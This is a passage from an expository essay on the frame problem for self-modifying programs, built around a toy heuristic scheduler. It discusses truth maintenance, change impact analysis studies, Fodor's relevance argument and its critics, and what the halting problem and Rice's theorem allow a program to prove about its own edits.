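| 3 | B will have 55 points after cycle 1 | node 1 and B's starting score |
| 4 | PICK will choose A in cycle 2 | nodes 2 and 3, and PICK's text |
| 5 | Cycle 2 will produce a useful entry | node 4 |
| 6 | STORE has its original text | out-list: "something has replaced STORE" |

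EDIT now replaces CREDIT, and the scheduler withdraws node 1. *Truth-Maintenance Procedure*, a summary of the relabelling method, gives the steps. The system collects the changed node and everything that follows from it. For each of these nodes, it looks for a valid, non-circular justification. If circular justifications were allowed, "A is the best heuristic" and "PICK runs A" could keep each other IN forever. If the system finds no valid, non-circular justification, it labels the node OUT. It then does the same for the consequences of any node whose label has changed.

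Here, nodes 2 to 5 all go OUT. The system never visits node 6, because nothing connects it to node 1. This handles the non-effects well, since the system spends no time on beliefs that the change doesn't reach. Node 6 also shows that an out-list can express the commonsense law of inertia, because the scheduler treats STORE as having its original text unless there is a reason to believe otherwise.

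The inference engine then adds a new premise, that CREDIT gives 10 points per entry. It again derives that A will have 60 points, so node 2 comes back IN with a new justification. It also derives that B will have 95 points and that PICK will choose B. If EDIT later restores the old CREDIT, the earlier beliefs come back IN by relabelling alone. Johan de Kleer, in *An Assumption Based TMS*, compares the system to a cache because it never has to make the same inference twice.

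The weakness is that the truth maintenance system has only the justifications that the inference engine gives it. *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems* describes an arrangement in which the engine instructs the system to create each node and justification, and specifies the premises. Suppose the scheduler once concluded that A is a good heuristic and recorded A's high score as the reason. That conclusion also depended on points being a fair measure of a heuristic's output, but the engine never recorded this dependency, so the belief stays IN after the edit.

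Omissions like this are likely because people and programs rarely record a condition that has never varied, but a program that rewrites itself can change those conditions. If the scheduler had never worked out what PICK would do in the next cycle, there would have been no node to relabel, and the edit would have triggered no warning.

One remedy is to have a machine record the dependencies. *Using Proof Dependencies to Manage Verification Projects* (Brugger, Keusch and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for program verifiers, which prove that code meets a specification. When a proof succeeds, the underlying solver can return the facts it used, and the tool traces each fact to the program statement that supplied it. In a small example, a procedure adds the whole numbers up to n and requires n to be at most 1,000. The record shows that none of the proofs uses this limit, so the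 programmer could remove it.

If such a record is complete, a self-modifying program can change any statement that a proved property does not depend on, directly or indirectly, and the property will still hold. Earlier tools could not guarantee this because they missed indirect dependencies, such as those that pass through a call to another procedure. Brugger and colleagues report that their analysis found the dependencies it needed to in realistic programs, including a verified Internet router. But the guarantee covers only properties that somebody has specified and proved, and nobody has proved anything about the usefulness of the scheduler's entries.

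### Following the code

Another way to follow a chain is to find the dependencies in the program's text. *Program slicing*, which Mark Weiser developed around 1980, starts from a variable at a particular line and works backward to collect every statement that could affect its value. Following the same links forward from an edit finds its effects. *Change impact analysis* is the general name for estimating which parts of a program a change will affect.

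A typical analysis uses two graphs. A *call graph* links each procedure to the procedures it calls. A *data-flow graph* links each place where the program writes a value to the places where it might read that value. The analysis starts from the edited line and collects everything it can reach by following these graphs.

In the scheduler, a main loop calls PICK, RUN, CREDIT and STORE on each cycle, and data flows between them as follows:

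- CREDIT writes the scores, and PICK reads them.
- PICK writes the name of the chosen heuristic, and RUN reads it.
- RUN produces the entries, and CREDIT and STORE read them.

Starting from the edited line in CREDIT, the analysis reaches PICK, then RUN, then STORE, and then CREDIT again, so it marks every procedure except EDIT. This is impressive in one respect, because the analysis found the effect on PICK although nobody had mentioned PICK or run the program.

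Unfortunately, the analysis would mark the same four procedures for almost any edit to that line. It would mark them even if B had started so far behind that the edit left A in front, or if the new CREDIT added 5 points twice instead of 10 points once, which would change nothing. This is because the analysis tracks only the paths an influence could take, not the values passed along them. An edit to EDIT would be worse, since EDIT can write to every procedure in the program.

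Larger programs have the same problem. Yan, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Code Understanding for Impact Analysis by Combining Transformers and Program Dependence*, note that methods based on program graphs or slicing tend to mark very large parts of a program as affected. Ren and colleagues had built Chianti, a tool that compares two versions of a Java program and finds the tests whose results the changes might alter. On a program called Daikon, it selected 52% of the tests on average. This roughly halves the work of checking, which is useful but still leaves a lot to do.

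### Links that the graphs miss

These graphs also leave out real dependencies. CREDIT and PICK never call each other and are connected only by the table of scores they share. An analysis that used the call graph alone and checked CREDIT's callers and the procedures it calls would find the main loop but miss PICK.

*Change Impact Recommendation for JavaScript* (Tavakoli and Alimadadi, 2026) describes several sources of hidden links between functions besides shared memory. One function may announce an event that triggers a second, which may set a timer that starts a third. Functions can also affect each other through a file or a database, or because they both rely on the same piece of text, such as a web address or an error code. Tracing the program while it runs finds many of these links, but only on paths that the available tests take.

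Code that the program chooses at run time is harder to deal with. RUN runs whichever heuristic PICK names, so RUN's text does not determine which code runs next. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) gives a thirteen-line Java example. The program stores the word "Target" in a variable, looks up the class of that name, and calls one of its methods. Any reader can see which method will run, but OPAL, a widely used analysis tool, resolves such a lookup only when the name is written in it as a constant. OPAL therefore leaves this call out of its call graph and gives no warning.

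Rafieian and colleagues compared the graphs from OPAL and two similar tools with what programs did when run, and found 1,459 calls that the graphs missed. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) mentions an earlier comparison by Aljawder, who found missing calls in 62 of 92 Android apps.

Unlike ordinary programs, a program that can rewrite itself can make its own code easier to analyse. Rafieian and colleagues had a coding agent rewrite programs to remove the patterns that made the analysis miss calls, while keeping the programs' functions intact. It succeeded in 30 of 47 cases. But a program like the scheduler can also write entirely new code, and last week's analysis doesn't cover a procedure that EDIT wrote today. The scheduler would have to repeat the analysis for each proposed edit, using the new text.

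### How accurate the predictions are

Studies of impact analysis usually report a tool's *precision*, the share of the parts it marks that are actually affected, and its *recall*, the share of the affected parts that it marks. A tool that marked everything would have perfect recall but very low precision.

When the task is only to build the graphs, precision and recall can both be high. *CPyGraph* (2026) reports that its tool for Python programs found all 1,020 dependences in a purpose-built benchmark, with a precision of 91% to 95% depending on the tool's settings. *ArkAnalyzer* (2025) reports a recall of 94% or 88% on calls in real apps, depending on the algorithm.

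The figures are much lower when the task is to predict the consequences of real changes. In *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis*, Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2026) took 263 bug fixes from 22 Java projects and labelled some of the changes in each fix as the original repair and others as changes that the repair had made necessary. The tools had to predict the second group from the first. A simple analysis followed only direct links, such as those from a procedure to the procedures it calls. The best of the new methods used three agents based on the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to correct and extend the list that the simple analysis produced.

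| Study and method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Stengg and colleagues (2026), direct links only | 15.8% | 23.5% |
| Stengg and colleagues (2026), with three agents | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| Tavakoli and Alimadadi, run-time tracing, top 5 | 71% | not reported |
| Tavakoli and Alimadadi, run-time tracing, top 20 | 51% | not reported |
| Tavakoli and Alimadadi, run-time tracing, top 60 | 32% | not reported |

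So even the better method missed two thirds of the necessary changes, and two thirds of what it marked was wrong. There are reasons not to take these numbers too literally. The agents could not read the projects' source code, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was far from the strongest model available in 2026. The correct answers were also hard to determine. When three experienced programmers independently labelled the same 100 bug fixes, their sets of necessary changes overlapped by only 51% on average, so a tool that agreed perfectly with one of them would have got only a mediocre score against the other two.

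In an earlier study by the same group, *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis*, Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2025) asked GPT-5 to name the parts affected by each of 40 changes, without giving it any prior analysis of the code. Median precision and recall were both zero. GPT-5 had to find the code by web search, and stronger models have appeared since, so this result is weak evidence about what a current model could do if given the code directly.

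A more serious difficulty is that these Java studies count a part as affected only if somebody had to edit it. By that standard PICK would not count as affected, because its text doesn't need editing. The studies measure whether a tool can predict further edits, but the scheduler needs to predict changes in behaviour.

The study by Tavakoli and Alimadadi comes closer to what the scheduler needs. They took 50 changes to ten JavaScript applications and had two investigators list the functions that a programmer ought to inspect after each change, including those connected only through shared memory. PICK would belong on such a list. Their tool traced the programs as they ran and ranked the functions it thought relevant. Most of its first five suggestions were right, but precision fell as the list grew longer. (Some of this fall is unavoidable, because a list of 60 can't be all correct if fewer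 than 60 functions are relevant.)

They also tried predicting from a project's history, since functions that changed together may be related. At 60 suggestions, this method's precision was 41%, higher than that of tracing. Only 22% of the relevant functions that either method found at that length appeared on both lists, which suggests that each method alone missed many of them. History would not help with a procedure that EDIT had only just written.

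Even a list of affected procedures with perfect precision and recall would not be enough for EDIT to evaluate its change to CREDIT. The correct list is PICK, RUN, CREDIT and STORE, and it would be the same if the edit had raised the number of useful entries from one to ten.

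## Deciding which consequences to consider

Even with a list of everything an edit might affect, a program has to decide which effects are worth working out. After changing CREDIT, EDIT could work out the effects on the scores, the storage space for the new entries, the running time of each cycle or the number of useful entries. The owner cares about very few of these, and a program that works through them all may still be busy when it needs to act, as Dennett's robot R1D1 was.

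The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that ordinary computers cannot make this selection in the way people do. His position was surprising because it attacked the theory that thinking is computation over sentence-like symbols, and *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind* (Ludwig and Schneider, 2008) calls him the founding father of that theory.

### Fodor's argument

Fodor developed the argument in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), an essay from 1987 and *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). He began by imagining a robot that has started on some action, and asked how its program could determine which beliefs to re-evaluate. With the later additions, the argument goes roughly like this:

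1. Keeping beliefs accurate is like testing hypotheses in science.
2. Anything a thinker believes could turn out to be relevant to any hypothesis. Fodor's word for this is *isotropic*.
3. How well supported a belief is depends on the whole system of beliefs, including how simple that system is. Fodor's word for this is *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.
4. Classical computation responds only to the form of each symbol, and a symbol's form is the same whatever other symbols surround it.
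5. So classical computation cannot respond to the properties of the whole system, and cannot select what is relevant.

*The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis* (Dietrich and Fields, 1995) quotes Fodor's slogan for isotropy, "our botany constrains our astronomy". Fodor did think that computation could explain perception. In his theory, vision and hearing are *modules*, each with its own small database, and they are fast because they ignore nearly everything else the person knows. But a rational thinker deciding what to believe has no fixed database to stay within.

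In 1987, Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". If anything could be relevant, a robot that has checked a thousand consequences can't be sure that the next one doesn't involve the bomb.

The fourth premise comes from the 2000 book, where Fodor gives the example of the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow. This thought complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but makes no difference to a plan to drive there, even though the sentence in the head has the same form in both cases. Fodor concluded that a thought's effect on the simplicity of a plan cannot come from its form, which is all that a classical computation can use.

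### The same form can have different effects

Ludwig and Schneider set out the 2000 argument in ten steps and reject the seventh, the claim that if a belief always contributes the same thing to a theory, it must always make the theory simpler or more complicated by the same amount. They reply that adding a gram to the Moon barely changes its size, but adding a gram to a star on the brink of collapse may change its size enormously. The effect of adding the same mass depends on what was already there.

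Fodor had made this distinction himself. The sentence "John loves Mary" adds three words to any text, but whether the total is odd or even depends on the rest of the text. He denied that simplicity works this way.

The scheduler is another example. The new CREDIT has the same text whatever the scores are, but whether it puts B in front depends on how many points B starts with. A computer that runs the five procedures will get the right result either way, even though it only operates on the form of symbols. So the fourth premise may be true, but the conclusion about whole systems doesn't follow from it.

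Ludwig and Schneider don't claim to have shown that thinking is computation. They consider it an empirical question whether some property that matters to thought can't be explained by the fixed properties of its parts. They expect the answer to be no, because there are precedents in physics. Kepler's laws, for example, are about planets, but they follow from more basic laws that don't mention planets.

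This criticism does not resolve the problem of isotropy, which Ludwig and Schneider treat separately. A program that examined all its beliefs might well find the relevant ones, but it would be far too slow to be a plausible model of a person. Ludwig and Schneider regard this as an unsolved puzzle for cognitive science and see no proof that it cannot be solved. This supports the conclusion that nobody had shown how a classical program could find what is relevant quickly enough, which is weaker than Fodor's conclusion.

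### Whether people meet Fodor's standard

Dietrich and Fields argue that nothing could meet the standard set by Fodor's comparison with science. We can rarely tell in advance which facts bear on a hypothesis. If we could, they point out, we would already know which facts are relevant to curing AIDS. They conclude that if being isotropic and Quinean means never arbitrarily leaving out relevant evidence, then no physical system can be both, whether it is a computer or, by implication, a brain. In a dissertation on Fodor, Deise (2008) similarly argues that Fodor's case rests on a norm of rationality that nobody could satisfy.

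Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, give a more everyday version of the objection. You are cooking for Granny, and you choose osso bucco because she likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant that specialises in it. But she also once complained that good veal was impossible to find, and you didn't think of that. You used only some of the relevant evidence in your memory, as people always do. If rationality required you to use all of it, they ask, why would it not also require you to search the libraries?

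Pinker (2005), in *So How Does the Mind Work?*, objects to Fodor's comparison of everyday thinking with scientific inference, because it measures one person's common sense against what the scientific community achieved over millennia. *Fodor on global cognition and scientific inference* (2016) defends the view that the two are alike, although not in exactly the way Fodor claimed.

People may be doing something much less impressive than Fodor supposed, in which case their success is no evidence that they have a power computers lack. This is a good reply to Fodor, but it is less useful to somebody designing a self-modifying program, who still needs the program to choose well among consequences, though not perfectly.

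### Fridgeons

In the 1987 essay, Fodor also attacked the assumption that most things stay the same when something happens. He defined a *fridgeon* as any particle that exists at a time when his fridge is switched on. Every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon when he switches the fridge on and stops being one when he switches it off, so a trivial action changes a huge number of facts.

Logic can handle this case, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a concise formula can describe the fridge's effect on fridgeons. But the example shows that "most things stay the same" is true only relative to a choice of predicates, the terms we use to describe the world. Switching on a fridge changes very little under ordinary predicates, but it changes something about everything if we add "is a fridgeon". A designer who relies on the law of inertia has already chosen predicates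 that make it work, and Fodor wanted to know what principle justifies the choice.

(The encyclopedia compares this to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction. Goodman defined "grue" so that it applies to green things before a certain time and to blue things afterwards. Every green emerald examined before that time is also grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green".)

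Sperber and Wilson reply that we have no use for fridgeons because nothing follows from a particle being one. By contrast, if you learn that some food is in a fridge, you can infer that it will keep longer and taste different.

*The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (Gryz, 2013) makes the better point that we don't need strange predicates to get this result. The location of an elementary particle is a natural property, and it changes even more often than whether something is a fridgeon. We ignore it because it is irrelevant to almost everything we do. If this is right, choosing predicates is part of the relevance problem.

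The choice matters in practice for a program that edits itself. If we describe the scheduler by the text of its five procedures, replacing CREDIT changes one fact out of five. If we instead use the predicate "belongs to a program that pays by the entry", the same edit changes a fact about each of the five, and for most purposes knowing this is as useless as knowing which particles are fridgeons.

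The predicate "receives the same inputs as before" is also relational, but a lot follows from it. After the edit, it becomes false of PICK, RUN, CREDIT and STORE, because the new scores lead to a different heuristic and different entries. So a program can't ignore relational properties just because some are silly, and it can't assume that the properties that matter will mostly stay the same.

### Sleeping dogs, bananas and mandolins

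McDermott gave the best-known practical reply in a 1987 essay. Under his "sleeping dog" strategy, a program changes only the parts of its stored description that an action alters. The robot with the teacup would update the cup's position without spending any computation on its beliefs about the teapot. STRIPS worked in much this way, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so did most symbolic programs.

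The robot may miss the spoon. McDermott answered that people make mistakes too. A novice chess player often fails to see what a move will lead to, even though all the information is on the board. It seems unfair to expect a robot to foresee everything when we don't expect that of people.

This is a good answer to the demand for certainty, but people's mistakes aren't spread evenly over everything they could overlook. Somebody pulling a wagon might well forget about a spoon on it, but would be much less likely to forget about a time bomb. The sleeping dog strategy doesn't make a program any more careful about the bomb than about the spoon. R1 blew up because it updated the obvious facts and left the rest alone.

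Hayes, McCarthy's co-author, complained that Fodor had changed the subject. In a reply that Sperber and Wilson quote, he wrote that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". McCarthy's notes in *The Frame Problem in the 1980s* (1980) still define the frame problem as the narrow, logical one. Fodor described it much more broadly, and not always in the same way. He called it Hamlet's problem, the problem of separating "kooky" facts from useful ones, and "just the problem of nondemonstrative inference", which is inference where true premises don't guarantee the conclusion.

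Hayes had a point about the name. In *Framing the frame problem*, Lormand (1990) went further and argued that the philosophers' problems resemble the original only superficially, and that slight variations on familiar AI methods would solve them easily. The resemblance matters little here, since a program that edits itself has to choose which consequences to examine whatever we call the task. The claim that this is easy is harder to accept, because sleeping dogs was a familiar AI method and it doesn't cover how to make that choice.

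Another method is indexing, which lets a search engine find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second, without reading billions of pages during the search. A system can therefore draw on everything it has stored and still be fast, so isotropy alone doesn't make a task intractable. The encyclopedia's objection is that somebody had to type in the words, because an index can't work out that bananas are relevant to the problem.

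An index of which procedures read the score table would lead the scheduler straight from CREDIT to PICK. The index would take little work to maintain and would be quite useful, but the scheduler would consult it only if it had already identified the score table as something to check.

### A rule for when to stop

The economist Herbert Simon's idea of *bounded rationality* starts from the fact that thinking takes time and effort. A boundedly rational agent looks for a choice that is good enough, and stops looking when more thought would cost more than it is worth. This suggests a stopping rule for checking consequences:

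check a consequence if p × L > c

Here p is the probability that the consequence will occur, L is the loss if it does, and c is the cost of checking. The rule assumes that a check will prevent the loss. If a check costs 2, a 1% risk of losing 1,000 is worth checking because the expected loss is 10, but a 1% risk of losing 5 is not, because the expected loss is only 0.05. This answers Hamlet's problem without requiring certainty, and a robot that used the rule would stop thinking about the walls.

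Fodor replied in his books of 2000 and 2008 that appealing to limits doesn't explain where to draw them. The stopping rule needs estimates of p and L for each consequence, but to make them, a program must already have thought of that consequence and have some idea of how much it matters. Making the estimates also takes computation. If an edit has 10,000 possible consequences and each estimate uses computation worth 0.1, the program will use 1,000 worth of computation deciding what to check, which is as much as the loss it was trying to avoid.

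A program could avoid some of this by estimating risks for whole classes of edits. If it has recorded 200 edits to scoring rules, and 10 of them did serious harm, it can assign the next such edit a 5% risk without working out that edit's particular consequences. If the possible loss is 300 units, the expected loss is 15, so a check that uses 2 units is worth making.

But the change to CREDIT is also a small edit to a line of arithmetic. If only 1 in 200 such edits did serious harm, the expected loss is 1.5 and the program should skip the check. The records for both classes could be correct, and the program would still have to decide which class is relevant to this edit. Fodor's rejoinder therefore still has some force. It shows that the rule is not a complete method for finding what is relevant, though a program with decent records may still do well.

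Sperber and Wilson propose a way to do without explicit estimates. In their theory, information is more relevant the more it changes what you believe, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. They suggest that the mind responds only to whether a line of thought is becoming more or less productive as it continues. It starts with whatever is easiest to think of, puts more effort into productive lines of thought, and drops the others after a grace period.

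This avoids the need to judge relevance beforehand, but it sometimes stops too early, as Sperber and Wilson accept. The CREDIT edit could easily be one of those cases, depending on which heuristic the scheduler happens to look at first. If it starts by working out A's score after the first cycle, it gets 60, the same as under the old rule, and with a short grace period it would conclude that the edit changes nothing of interest. If it starts with B, it gets 95 instead of 55, which gives it a reason to go on to PICK.

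Sperber and Wilson can reply that evolution and learning have shaped human memory so that what comes to mind easily is usually worth thinking about. That is plausible for snakes and sudden noises, but neither process has had time to shape how a program recalls a procedure it has just written.

### The regress of contexts

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, thought rules for relevance could never be enough, because what matters depends on the context. A program must recognise the context by its features, but to do that it must already know which features are relevant.

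Dreyfus gives the example of a program that interprets a picture. To interpret two dots as eyes, it must already have recognised a face. To recognise the face, it must have separated its shape and hair from shadows and highlights, and it can do that only if it expects to find faces in the picture, as it would in a picture of people at home. It then has to recognise the home as a home. Recognising each context requires a broader one, and Dreyfus called this "a regress of contexts".

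In *Cognition in Context*, Wheeler (2008) uses the regress to argue against bounded rationality. Suppose the program limits its search with rules of thumb, such as ignoring any feature that two options share. If it has to decide when each rule applies, it needs another rule for that, and the regress starts again. If it applies the rules everywhere, there is no reason to expect that what they leave out will be irrelevant. Wheeler also reports Horgan and Tienson's point that a system can't solve the problem by retrieving an item and then judging its relevance, since it would have to do this for every item.

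The encyclopedia mentions the obvious hope that the regress stops somewhere, and in a small enough world it does. A chess program doesn't have to work out that it is playing chess, because its programmer built that in. Wheeler says that most AI research avoided the frame problem this way, by using closed worlds in which the designer could list every context and everything relevant to it.

He also thinks that some machines have their context built in, without any rules to represent it. His example is Barbara Webb's robot model of a female cricket, which finds a mate by moving toward the male's song. The eardrum nearer the sound vibrates more strongly. Two nerve cells, one connected to each ear, pass this signal to the system that controls her movements, and their activity dies away at a rate that fits the song's rhythm. Sounds with the wrong rhythm don't make her move, so she doesn't have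 to pick out the song as relevant from among other sounds.

This works within one context. Wheeler treats as a separate problem how a machine moves between contexts when nobody can say in advance how many there will be. For that he looks to systems in which each part continually affects and is affected by many others. Dreyfus objected that this school's robots respond only to fixed features of their surroundings and so "finesse rather than solve the frame problem".

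A designer could give the scheduler something like the cricket's ear by making every edit to CREDIT trigger a count of useful entries. This would work well until EDIT moved the scoring into another procedure. Wheeler's remedy for open-ended contexts looks even less promising for a program that edits itself. It might help a machine notice what is relevant, but it would also make the effects of the machine's edits harder to predict. If each part's role depends on what many others are doing, an edit to one part could change the role of any other.

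### When the program is its own subject

A program that reasons about its own text can decide which consequences to consider more easily than a robot in a house can. The text is finite, the program can read all of it, and only the text and the edit are relevant to a property of the text. In this respect, the text is like the closed worlds where older AI programs succeeded.

A program that can inspect all of its procedures may still not have time to consider them in every combination. With 200 procedures, there are 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. These combinations can matter, since the effect of a new RUN on the scores depended on which CREDIT was in place. But the program can use records and graphs to rule out most combinations, and if it misses one, it can look again because no relevant procedure is hidden from it.

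The difficulty returns when the program considers its performance, because performance depends on the world outside the program. Suppose the owner starts passing the scheduler's entries to a colleague who wants a large number of very short notes. Some entries that were trivial are now useful, and the change to CREDIT may be an improvement. This new arrangement doesn't alter the code, so the program could not have discovered it by reading the code, however thoroughly.

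The stopping rule also becomes harder to apply, because whether a check is worthwhile depends on how long the edit will stay in place, which depends on how soon somebody notices and undoes it. The original owner wants useful entries, so loss can be measured in useful entries. Over 10 cycles, the edit reduces their number from 10 to 1, a loss of 9. Over 1,000 cycles, it reduces their number from 1,000 to 1, a loss of 999. If the program assigns this outcome a 1% probability, the expected loss is 0.09 entries over 10 cycles and 9.99 over 1,000. If the effort of checking is equivalent to losing 2 entries, the check is worthwhile only over the longer period.

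If EDIT changes itself, the loss includes the effects of all the bad edits the new version will make and all the good ones it will miss. The program would have to estimate these effects before it had any idea what the edits would be.

### Neural networks and language models

Fodor aimed his argument at programs that store sentences and apply rules to them. A large language model has no list of separate beliefs to search, but that may not exempt it from the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Haselager and Van Rappard (1998) and Samuels (2010) for the view that the problem also arises for earlier neural networks. Wheeler's complaint about closed worlds also covered most research on neural networks.

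That complaint applies much less to language models, since they train on text about almost everything. If someone asks a current model what happens to a spoon when somebody takes the cup it is in out of a cupboard, the model will answer correctly without first considering the teapot. If the relevance problem is just getting a machine to do this in ordinary cases, then language models have gone a long way towards solving it. They are at least a serious difficulty for the view that no computer could solve it.

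One could also say that language models avoid the problem the way the cricket does. Training has shaped the model so that some words in its input strongly influence the answer and others have almost no effect. The model doesn't have to list the irrelevant facts and reject them. On this description, the model picks out what is relevant based on cases like those in its training, and it should be least reliable in cases unlike them. A procedure that a program has just invented for itself could be such a case.

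Part of the problem remains however it is described. A model can use only what is in its input and what it learned in training. When a coding agent works on a program too large to read at once, the agent or somebody else has to choose which files to open. That choice is the relevance problem again, and indexing and searching help only to the extent that somebody searches for the right thing. A stronger model with the code in its input should do better than the agents that Stengg and colleagues tested, but how much better should be measured on changes to real programs, because answers about cups and spoons are a poor guide to it.

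## What can be proved about a change before it is made

A program that could prove its edits harmless would not have to guess which of their consequences deserve attention, because a proof about every input also covers the inputs nobody thought of. Impact analysis would still help it find the proof by listing the procedures to look at. But there are limits to what a program can prove about programs, and more limits to what it can prove about itself.

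### No procedure can judge every edit

The *halting problem* is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop when it runs on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program solves it. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. We could then write a program D that reads another program's text and runs H to check whether that program would stop when run on its own text. D then runs forever if H outputs yes, and stops if H outputs no. Now run D on its own text. If D stops, H must have output no, which was wrong. If D runs forever, H must have output yes, which was also wrong. So H cannot exist.

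It follows quickly that no program can decide whether an arbitrary edit preserves behaviour. Suppose the scheduler had a checker, SAME, that compared the old and new texts of a procedure and always answered correctly whether they do the same thing on every input. Take any program M and any input i, and write a new STORE with two steps:

1. Run M on i in a separate part of memory, and throw away whatever it produces.
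2. Do exactly what the old STORE did.

If M stops on i, the new STORE saves the same entries as the old one, only later. If M never stops, the new STORE never reaches step 2 and saves nothing. SAME would therefore answer yes exactly when M stops on i, which would solve the halting problem. Since no program can do that, SAME can't exist.

A program might only need to check whether an edit makes things worse, but this is no easier to decide, since the new STORE is worse than the old one exactly when M never stops. *Rice's theorem* generalises the point to properties of what a program computes, as opposed to properties of its text. No procedure can decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

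### What this leaves open

The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every edit, but not one that sometimes returns "unknown" and is otherwise right. Such a checker could easily approve an edit that renames a variable throughout a procedure, and compilers rely on similar arguments when they rearrange programs to make them faster.

This is less of a problem for a self-modifying program, because it proposes its own edits. EDIT has to check the strange STORE containing M only if EDIT wrote that STORE. It could reject every edit that gets a "don't know" and keep the ones it can prove safe. It would then miss some good edits, and nobody can say in advance how many.

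Questions about a limited run are also decidable. A program can find out what the scheduler will do in its first ten cycles by running a copy for ten cycles, as long as each cycle finishes and the program has the inputs. In principle, this extends to any computer with a fixed amount of memory. A memory of k bits has 2ᵏ possible states, so a program that receives no new input must either stop within 2ᵏ steps or return to an earlier state and then repeat forever. A larger computer could simulate that many steps to find out whether the program stops. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, which is too many steps for any real machine to run.

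A third possibility is to restrict the language. Reiter's *On Self-Modifying Programs* (1972) studies programs whose instructions can overwrite other instructions. In his language, the number of instructions is fixed and an instruction can be replaced only by one that the program already contains, so each program has finitely many versions. Reiter gave an algorithm that makes a separate copy of each instruction for each version in which it can occur. The result is an ordinary program that never modifies itself but carries out the same operations and tests in the same order. Halting and equivalence are decidable for ordinary programs of this simple type, so they are also decidable for the self-modifying ones.

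If EDIT could only choose among three prewritten texts for each of the five procedures, the scheduler would have at most 3⁵ = 243 versions, and we could apply Reiter's approach to the order in which its operations run. The method treats each operation as a letter with no meaning, so it would treat adding 5 points twice as different from adding 10 points once. But any two programs it proves equivalent are equivalent whatever the operations do.

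Reiter also considered programs that can grow. In his example, the program repeatedly tests a condition, and each time the condition is true it adds another copy of an operation A to itself. When the condition is false, it runs all the copies and stops. If the condition is true four times, it runs A five times. No program of the simple type can do this, because it would have to count without limit. The example shows that Reiter's guarantee no longer applies once programs can grow, but not that equivalence is undecidable for every kind of growing program. EDIT can write any text, so the guarantee doesn't cover the scheduler either.

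### Is the frame problem undecidable?

In *Equivalence of the Frame and Halting Problems*, Dietrich and Fields (2020) argue that in an open environment the frame problem is exactly as hard as the halting problem, so no finite agent can solve it. If they are right, a program that acts in the open world can never reliably predict what its actions, including those on itself, will change.

Dietrich and Fields describe a finite agent, A, in an environment that is larger than A and that A can only partly observe. They also give A a complete copy of its own program. They call this assumption "enormously generous", and it makes A a good stand-in for a reflective program. A has to predict its own next state, which depends on what it observes next. That depends on how the hidden part of the environment acts on the visible part, so A needs a theory of something it can't see. Dietrich and Fields accept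 that in a closed domain, with a finite list of objects and properties, an agent can solve the frame problem by going through the list.

The attempted proof that the frame problem and the halting problem are equivalent has two directions. One starts from the frame problem. If A can't work out the environment's next state, the argument goes, then A doesn't have the full state of the world or the algorithm that produces the next state. So A can't build anything that decides whether this algorithm halts on this state, and halting is undecidable for A.

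An agent may be unable to predict something because it can't observe the relevant facts or because no general method can compute the answer. Suppose a switch in a locked room controls a lamp in the agent's room, so that the lamp is on exactly when the switch was closed a second ago. The lamp's state is easy to compute from the switch's, but the agent can't predict the lamp because it can't see the switch. In the halting problem, we have the whole text of the program and the whole input, and there is still no general method for determining whether the program halts.

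We can test the claimed equivalence by giving A a magic box that determines whether any program halts. If the two problems were equally hard, the box would let A solve the frame problem. But it wouldn't help with the lamp, because A still wouldn't know the position of the switch.

No program solves the halting problem in general. Dietrich and Fields infer from this that a system A can't deduce whether its own next state is a halting state, even with complete information about its present state, and so can't deduce its next state at all. But the halting problem is about whether a program will *ever* stop. We can find out whether it stops at the next step by applying the rule for one step and checking the result. The system may be too small or too slow to do this for a whole environment, but a lack of resources doesn't make the problem undecidable.

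It's also doubtful that halting is undecidable for the finite agents Dietrich and Fields assume. A larger machine can decide whether a machine with finite memory halts, because it can check for repeated states. A itself can't do this for systems larger than A, but that doesn't make the problem undecidable. A also can't multiply two numbers that are too long to fit in its memory, and multiplication is still decidable. Dietrich and Fields would have a better defence if the environment were unlimited, since a finite agent with an unlimited notebook is as powerful as any Turing machine, but their proof assumes only that the environment is larger than A.

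Dietrich and Fields also offer a shorter argument from Rice's theorem. They identify the frame problem with deciding whether a given program correctly computes what needs updating after any action in an open environment, which is undecidable by Rice's theorem. But this doesn't show that the frame problem has no solution, because a program could solve it even if no procedure can recognise every program that does. Similarly, no procedure can decide for every program whether it adds whole numbers correctly, yet there are programs that add correctly, and we can prove that some of them do. The argument even requires that solvers exist. If there were none, a program that always output "no" would correctly decide whether any given program was a solver.

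I therefore don't think much of the proof is sound, but its set-up still supports a more modest conclusion. An agent that can't see everything that affects it will sometimes be wrong, however well it reasons. The scheduler was in this position when its owner started passing the entries to a colleague. Such errors come from missing information, so a program can reduce them by observing more, which would not help if the answer were impossible to compute.

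### The frame rule

Proof does much better on the narrower question of which parts of memory a piece of code leaves alone. Around 2000, John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed *separation logic* to answer it. A typical statement in this logic has the form {P} C {Q}. It means that if P is true of the memory when code C starts, then C runs without a memory error, and Q is true if C finishes. The *frame rule* is:

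from {P} C {Q}, infer {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

The expression P ∗ R means that the memory divides into two parts with no cell in common, and that P is true of one part and R of the other. So if C turns P into Q, it also does so when there is extra memory, and whatever was true of that extra memory is still true afterwards.

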